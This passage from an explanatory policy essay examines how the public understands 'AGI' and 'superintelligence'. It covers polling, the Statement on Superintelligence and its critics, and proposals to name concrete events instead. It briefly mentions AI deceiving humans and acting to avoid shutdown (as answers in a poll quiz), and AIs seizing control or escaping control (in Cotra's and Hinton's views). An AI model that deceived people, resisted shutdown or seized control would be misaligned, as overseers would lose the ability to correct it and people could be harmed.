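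Governments can also act without a defined term or a threshold. In June 2026, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. It was quick, but without a written rule, a developer can't check in advance whether its next model complies.

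## What the public understands by these terms

Members of Congress who want to ban superintelligence need voters' support. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which Senator Sanders quoted in his March bill, proposes keeping a ban in place until there is "strong public buy-in". What people outside the field think the word means therefore matters, but researchers know little about it. Pollsters usually ask about "AI" in general, or describe a future system and ask for an opinion of it. Neither method shows what people understand by "AGI" or "superintelligence" when the terms are given without a description.

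### What people picture

The best evidence about the public's spontaneous associations is for the word "AI" itself. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, either in general or by brand, and only 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*).

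This affects how to read the polls that politicians quote. In October 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Many of them presumably had something like ChatGPT in mind. A person can want human control over a chatbot that gives bad medical advice without having thought about a machine that outwits governments.

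Recognition of the more specialized terms is harder to establish. Morning Consult's *AI Users Support a Pause As Singularity Fears Ramp Up* dates from when two in three US adults had never used an AI tool, yet three in five said they had seen, read or heard at least something about AGI, and two in five said they knew of the singularity. People tend to overstate what they have heard of, and someone who had only seen a headline about AGI could accurately say they had seen "something" about it.

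In a survey of 3,500 Americans that ended in 2023, 30 percent believed that AI able to do any human task already existed, according to BroBible's summary of a New Scientist report. BroBible is a men's entertainment site and its account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence for the exact figure. If the figure is roughly right, tens of millions of Americans believed AGI existed three years before OpenAI's president declared that it did.

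### How the name changes the answer

That survey, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, was nationally representative, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). It also asked when three kinds of AI would arrive. Two other polls asked similar questions using different terms for the AI. The British firm Public First (2025) ran one. The other, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), accompanied the Statement on Superintelligence.

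| Survey | Name of the system | When people expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | Artificial general intelligence | Median of 2 years |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | Human-level AI | Median of 5 years |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | Artificial superintelligence | Median of 5 years |
| Public First, 2025 | AGI | Just over 21 percent said before the end of the decade |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | "Expert-level AI" | 49 percent said within 2 years |
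| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | "Superhuman AI" | 49 percent said within 5 years |

The first two rows differ, though they should match if AGI means AI at about the human level. The post *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* takes the answers at face value: the typical adult expects AI to become general first and human-level shortly afterwards. On this reading, the public uses "general" much as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do, to mean breadth without any particular level of skill. The same people gave five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, which leaves no time for a takeoff between them. However, the two answers may match only because people tend to choose round numbers when they are guessing.

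The 2025 polls suggest the opposite. About a fifth of Americans expected "AGI" by the end of the decade, but nearly half expected "expert-level AI" by the autumn of 2027, even though the Bryson Gillette poll described it as a system that could do original research and run a company by itself. The polls differed in more than the term they used, so the gap doesn't measure the term's effect. Perhaps many people who didn't recognize "AGI" declined to give it a date. But the table does show that nobody can assume "AGI" makes the future sound nearer or further away.

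An experiment would isolate the effect of the label, but the closest experiments test terms other than these. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) reports two experiments in which different people judged automated decision systems under different names, such as "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence". The researchers concluded that terminology matters, including for how much people trust a system.

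Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, varied how AI systems were described while keeping their names the same. They recruited Americans online and analyzed 815 responses. Participants answered similar questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Other pairs of texts varied the wording in the same way for systems that recommend films and products. The human-like wording had little or no effect on opinions about losing control of AI, replacing workers or testing for safety.

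A fifth group of 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe, and their views shifted substantially. So a single reading session can change people's views, although the choice of verbs did not change them.

The two findings are consistent if changing a noun affects what people think they are judging but changing a verb doesn't. Replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" changes a noun, so the older experiments are probably the better guide, though this is an inference from studies of other words. A direct test would ask three randomly assigned groups about the same law, using "AGI" for one, "superintelligence" for another and only a description for the third. No results from such a test seem to have been published. Changing "every task" to "every occupation" moved AI researchers' forecast by 69 years, so an effect of wording on the public would not be surprising.

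Evidence on press usage is even thinner, because it consists of examples rather than counts. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complained in the journal Science that AGI's popularity as a term in business, government and media makes its meaning look settled when it isn't (Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*). Even careful articles add to the confusion. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the coinage to the mid-20th century, about forty years before Gubrud's paper, and its opening passage treats AGI and "superintelligent computers" as the same goal. Ordinary news stories probably do the same, given that a science magazine did so in an article about the term's unclear meaning.

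### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and public buy-in.

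The demand doesn't define superintelligence, but a paragraph above it describes companies' aim of building superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition but a little stricter, since the system must beat all humans. The demand's two conditions are also undefined, though both involve judgment. It is unclear what share of scientists makes a broad consensus, or whether 55 percent in a poll would count as strong buy-in.

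The signatories were unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and the actor Stephen Fry. The number of signatures later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition on another site. The signatories may not all have meant the same thing by the word. Hinton has warned about machines that escape control, while some of the others may have signed mainly out of fear that people would become economically obsolete or lose civil liberties, which the petition's context paragraph also mentions.

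Critics focused on what a ban would require. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, collects the exchanges in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought any workable version of the statement "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would take a global body with unchecked power. He also couldn't see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

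Krishnan's phrase describes the letter as being about all AI, when it is about only one kind. Mowshowitz points out that Krishnan also doubts that even AGI is coming soon, and that if it isn't, a ban on superintelligence would stop nothing for years. That reply holds as long as someone can tell which projects might produce a superintelligence. One reader of the post doubted that anyone could, arguing that a company with a true AGI would only have to add hardware to speed up its thinking or run parallel copies.

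Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, answered Ball that campaigners were right to demand an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that restrictions on child labor are far easier to put into practice. Both points hold up. A moral demand can come before its definitions, but an inspector can find out how old a child is. When Sanders and Casar had to write the demand about AI down as law, they produced a text that covers today's chatbots.

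### What the poll asked

Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It avoided both contested terms. Respondents read about "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman AI", which would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Each description came with examples, such as diagnosing illnesses as well as specialists for the first and designing even better AI systems for the second. Respondents then gave their view of how each should be developed:

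| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 percent | 30 percent |
| Only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe | 40 percent | 34 percent |
| Ambiguous answers | 22 percent | 16 percent |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17 percent | 16 percent |

The rest weren't sure. The first two rows for superhuman AI add up to the 64 percent that the Institute publicized. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* is one of the few news reports to report them separately. The difference matters because people who say "never" and people who say "yes, once it's safe" agree about what to do now, but the second group wants superhuman AI eventually. The question also didn't mention a legal prohibition, so it isn't quite a poll on the Statement.

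Older research appears to conflict with more recent polling. Jones and Skiena surveyed American adults in 2021 and 2023, and both samples weakly favored building AGI (*What does the American public really think of AI?*, 2024). Opinion may have turned since then, but the answer options may also explain some of the difference. A person who weakly favors AGI could still choose "only after confirmation" when a pollster offers it, and 40 percent of respondents chose it for expert-level AI.

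Tegmark stretched the result further when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent who chose "as quickly as possible" from 100. His 95 percent therefore includes the roughly 11 percent who would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, and everyone who wasn't sure. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) similarly treats the 5 percent as the only supporters of the status quo, although "normal business processes" arguably describes the status quo in the United States better.

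The descriptions were fairly balanced, giving the case for and against each system, but Bryson Gillette told respondents that critics warn of "significant risks" from expert-level AI and "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. The stronger adjective may explain some of the rise in "never" answers from 17 to 30 percent. Respondents also read that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks.

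Some respondents probably agreed with whatever they read. Among those who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation had the most support of any approach. Since a majority supported each, some respondents must have supported both.

The Institute emphasizes that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Among those with high knowledge scores, 72 percent wanted superhuman AI to be developed either never or only once it is safe, against 49 percent of those with low scores. But the scores came from a quiz about what AI can already do, and the correct answers included deceiving humans and acting to avoid shutdown. People already frightened of AI would tend to get those right even if they knew no more about it than other people.

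Later polls suggest that support for a ban depends heavily on what other options people are given. In June 2026, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that 1,007 likely voters preferred required safety standards to an outright ban by 66 to 21 percent. When the only other choice was no rules, they preferred a temporary ban. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options on pace, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. So perhaps a fifth to a third of Americans want to stop outright when they have a moderate option, and most want development to be slower and safer than it is now.

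### Whether people were answering about an assistant

By October 2025, Meta was already using "superintelligence" to describe an assistant in a pair of glasses. A skeptic could therefore say that the public was rejecting a word that had come to mean two different things, and that nobody knows which meaning people were rejecting.

The objection largely doesn't apply to the poll, because respondents never had to interpret the word "superintelligence". They read that superhuman AI might outmaneuver human organizations in a military campaign, which doesn't describe a shopping assistant. However, Bryson Gillette also named Meta and OpenAI as companies that had said they intended to build such a system. Respondents who knew Zuckerberg's July letter could have pictured something much milder, but few respondents can have known it that well.

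This objection applies more strongly to the Statement, because a hurried signer may read only the demand. It would apply much more strongly to a new poll that used the word "superintelligence" without defining it, because President Trump has since said he will call all AI "superintelligence". If a pollster asked next month about banning it, some people would answer about the machine Bostrom described, others about Meta's glasses and perhaps others about spam filters, and the pollster couldn't tell which. Pollsters can best avoid this by describing the system without using the word, as Bryson Gillette did.

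### Dropping "AGI"

Researchers who speak to the public also have to decide what to do with the older term, AGI. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender would get rid of it. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call it a "vague signifier" whose definitions, such as the $100 billion profit test, mostly suit the finances of whoever is trying to build it. They argue that the term serves a political purpose by making public spending on data centers and a halt to state regulation seem necessary for future abundance. They suggest asking anyone who invokes it which social or political problems they want to hide.

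The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI isn't a useful milestone, because AI's effects on society depend on how people adopt it and don't arrive suddenly at any threshold of ability. Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News that AI has already disrupted classrooms and helped chemists, although people don't agree on whether it is general, and that the cost of each task may matter more than generality.

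The surveys support the charge of vagueness. The term is uninformative if the technology it names comes before human-level AI in one survey and after expert-level AI in others. The charge of self-interest is partly right too, although Hendrycks and his co-authors had no obvious financial reason to set a standard that every company fails.

Hanna and Bender's claim that talk of AGI serves to block regulation fits the polls badly. When Bryson Gillette described such systems without naming them, 73 percent of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development. The idea alarms people at least as readily as it impresses them. Hanna and Bender also doubt that programs that predict words could do science autonomously, but that doubt is weaker now that an OpenAI model has produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

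It would also be impractical for researchers to drop the word "AGI", because companies would keep using it, and people who had heard "something" about AGI would then learn the rest from the companies' press releases.

### Keeping it as a direction

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends the vague term by comparing it to "the Bay Area" as a driving destination. From far away, the name is enough to know which way to drive, even if you haven't picked one of the area's many towns.

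The comparison also shows when the defense stops working. San Francisco and San Jose are about 50 miles apart. That distance is less than 2 percent of the trip for a driver leaving New York, nearly 3,000 miles away, but more than half of it for one leaving Sacramento, about 90 miles from San Francisco. In 2002, when Goertzel was looking for a book title, every meaning of AGI lay decades ahead, and a machine that met one would have seemed a long way toward the others. In late 2026, AI had reached "emerging AGI" on Google DeepMind's scale three years earlier, Brockman thought OpenAI was already there, and the forecast date for general AI on Metaculus was still more than three years away. Once AGI has been reached in one sense but not in another, naming it as the goal no longer makes clear what is being aimed for.

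Irving's defense still works for naming a field or a conference. It works less well in a warning, where the listener wants to know how much time is left. In 2023, the AIMS respondents expected AGI in about two years. A researcher who told them only that AGI was near would have repeated what they already thought, about a machine they may have considered less than human.

### Naming events

Cotra tries to avoid the term, which she says "practically begs to be watered down". In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she proposes watching for a completely self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they depend on. The population would count as self-sufficient if the AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

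The AIs would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, etch chips and eventually invent replacements for whatever ran out. People would also have to have let them run the machinery. Cotra thinks such a population of AIs might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She expects many people who say AGI is already here to find this forecast crazy, and she sees that as an advantage because it exposes a hidden disagreement.

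She chose the event because AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. She concedes that there would probably be a period when a few humans still did odd jobs and nobody knew how replaceable they were. AIs might also seize control while they still needed people for physical work, so self-sufficiency could come too late to serve as a warning.

The polling gives this approach some support, because people distinguished between two unnamed systems once they had examples of what each could do. But in the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the text that affected people was the frightening one. A scenario that begins with everyone's death is also frightening, so it might leave listeners more worried and no better informed.

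One event can't cover everything the public cares about. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. AI could take most office jobs long before it could run a quartz mine. A researcher talking to truck drivers needs a different event, such as the first time a freight company operates without drivers.

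### Whether false alarms cost later warnings

People who keep hearing that AGI has arrived may stop listening to warnings about what comes next, and that would change how each proposal should be judged. No experiment seems to have tested this directly, and the polls provide only weak evidence.

YouGov asked Americans how they felt about advances in AI in March 2025 and again about a year later (YouGov 2025, 2026). Between the two polls, Altman announced that the takeoff had started, Musk said it was a hard takeoff, and Huang said AGI had been achieved. The shares who felt concerned (47 percent) and cautious (54 percent) didn't change, while the share who felt skeptical fell from 44 to 38 percent. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which the fall barely exceeds. Under the theory of false alarms, the share should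 have risen. "Skeptical" is ambiguous, though, since it could mean doubting that the advances are real or doubting that they are good.

Worry was also high after the Astra launch. Later that September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These polls followed both the attack on Hugging Face and the AGI claim, so alarm about the attack could hide a loss of belief caused by the claim.

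Quinnipiac also found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can evidently distrust the companies and still fear the technology, so the companies' mistakes may not damage other speakers' credibility. In the Bryson Gillette poll, respondents trusted university researchers most for guidance on AI safety. A premature announcement by those researchers could damage their credibility more than one by Huang could.

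The clearest case of a warning that hurt later ones is the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mowshowitz declined to sign it, and he writes that opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who never wanted that pause. He prefers a one-sentence statement from that May, which said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This is awkward for anyone who wants concrete warnings, because people still ridicule the one that named a model and a number of months. But companies were about to pass GPT-4's level of capability anyway, and passing it did no visible harm, whereas Cotra's event would be much harder to dismiss afterwards.
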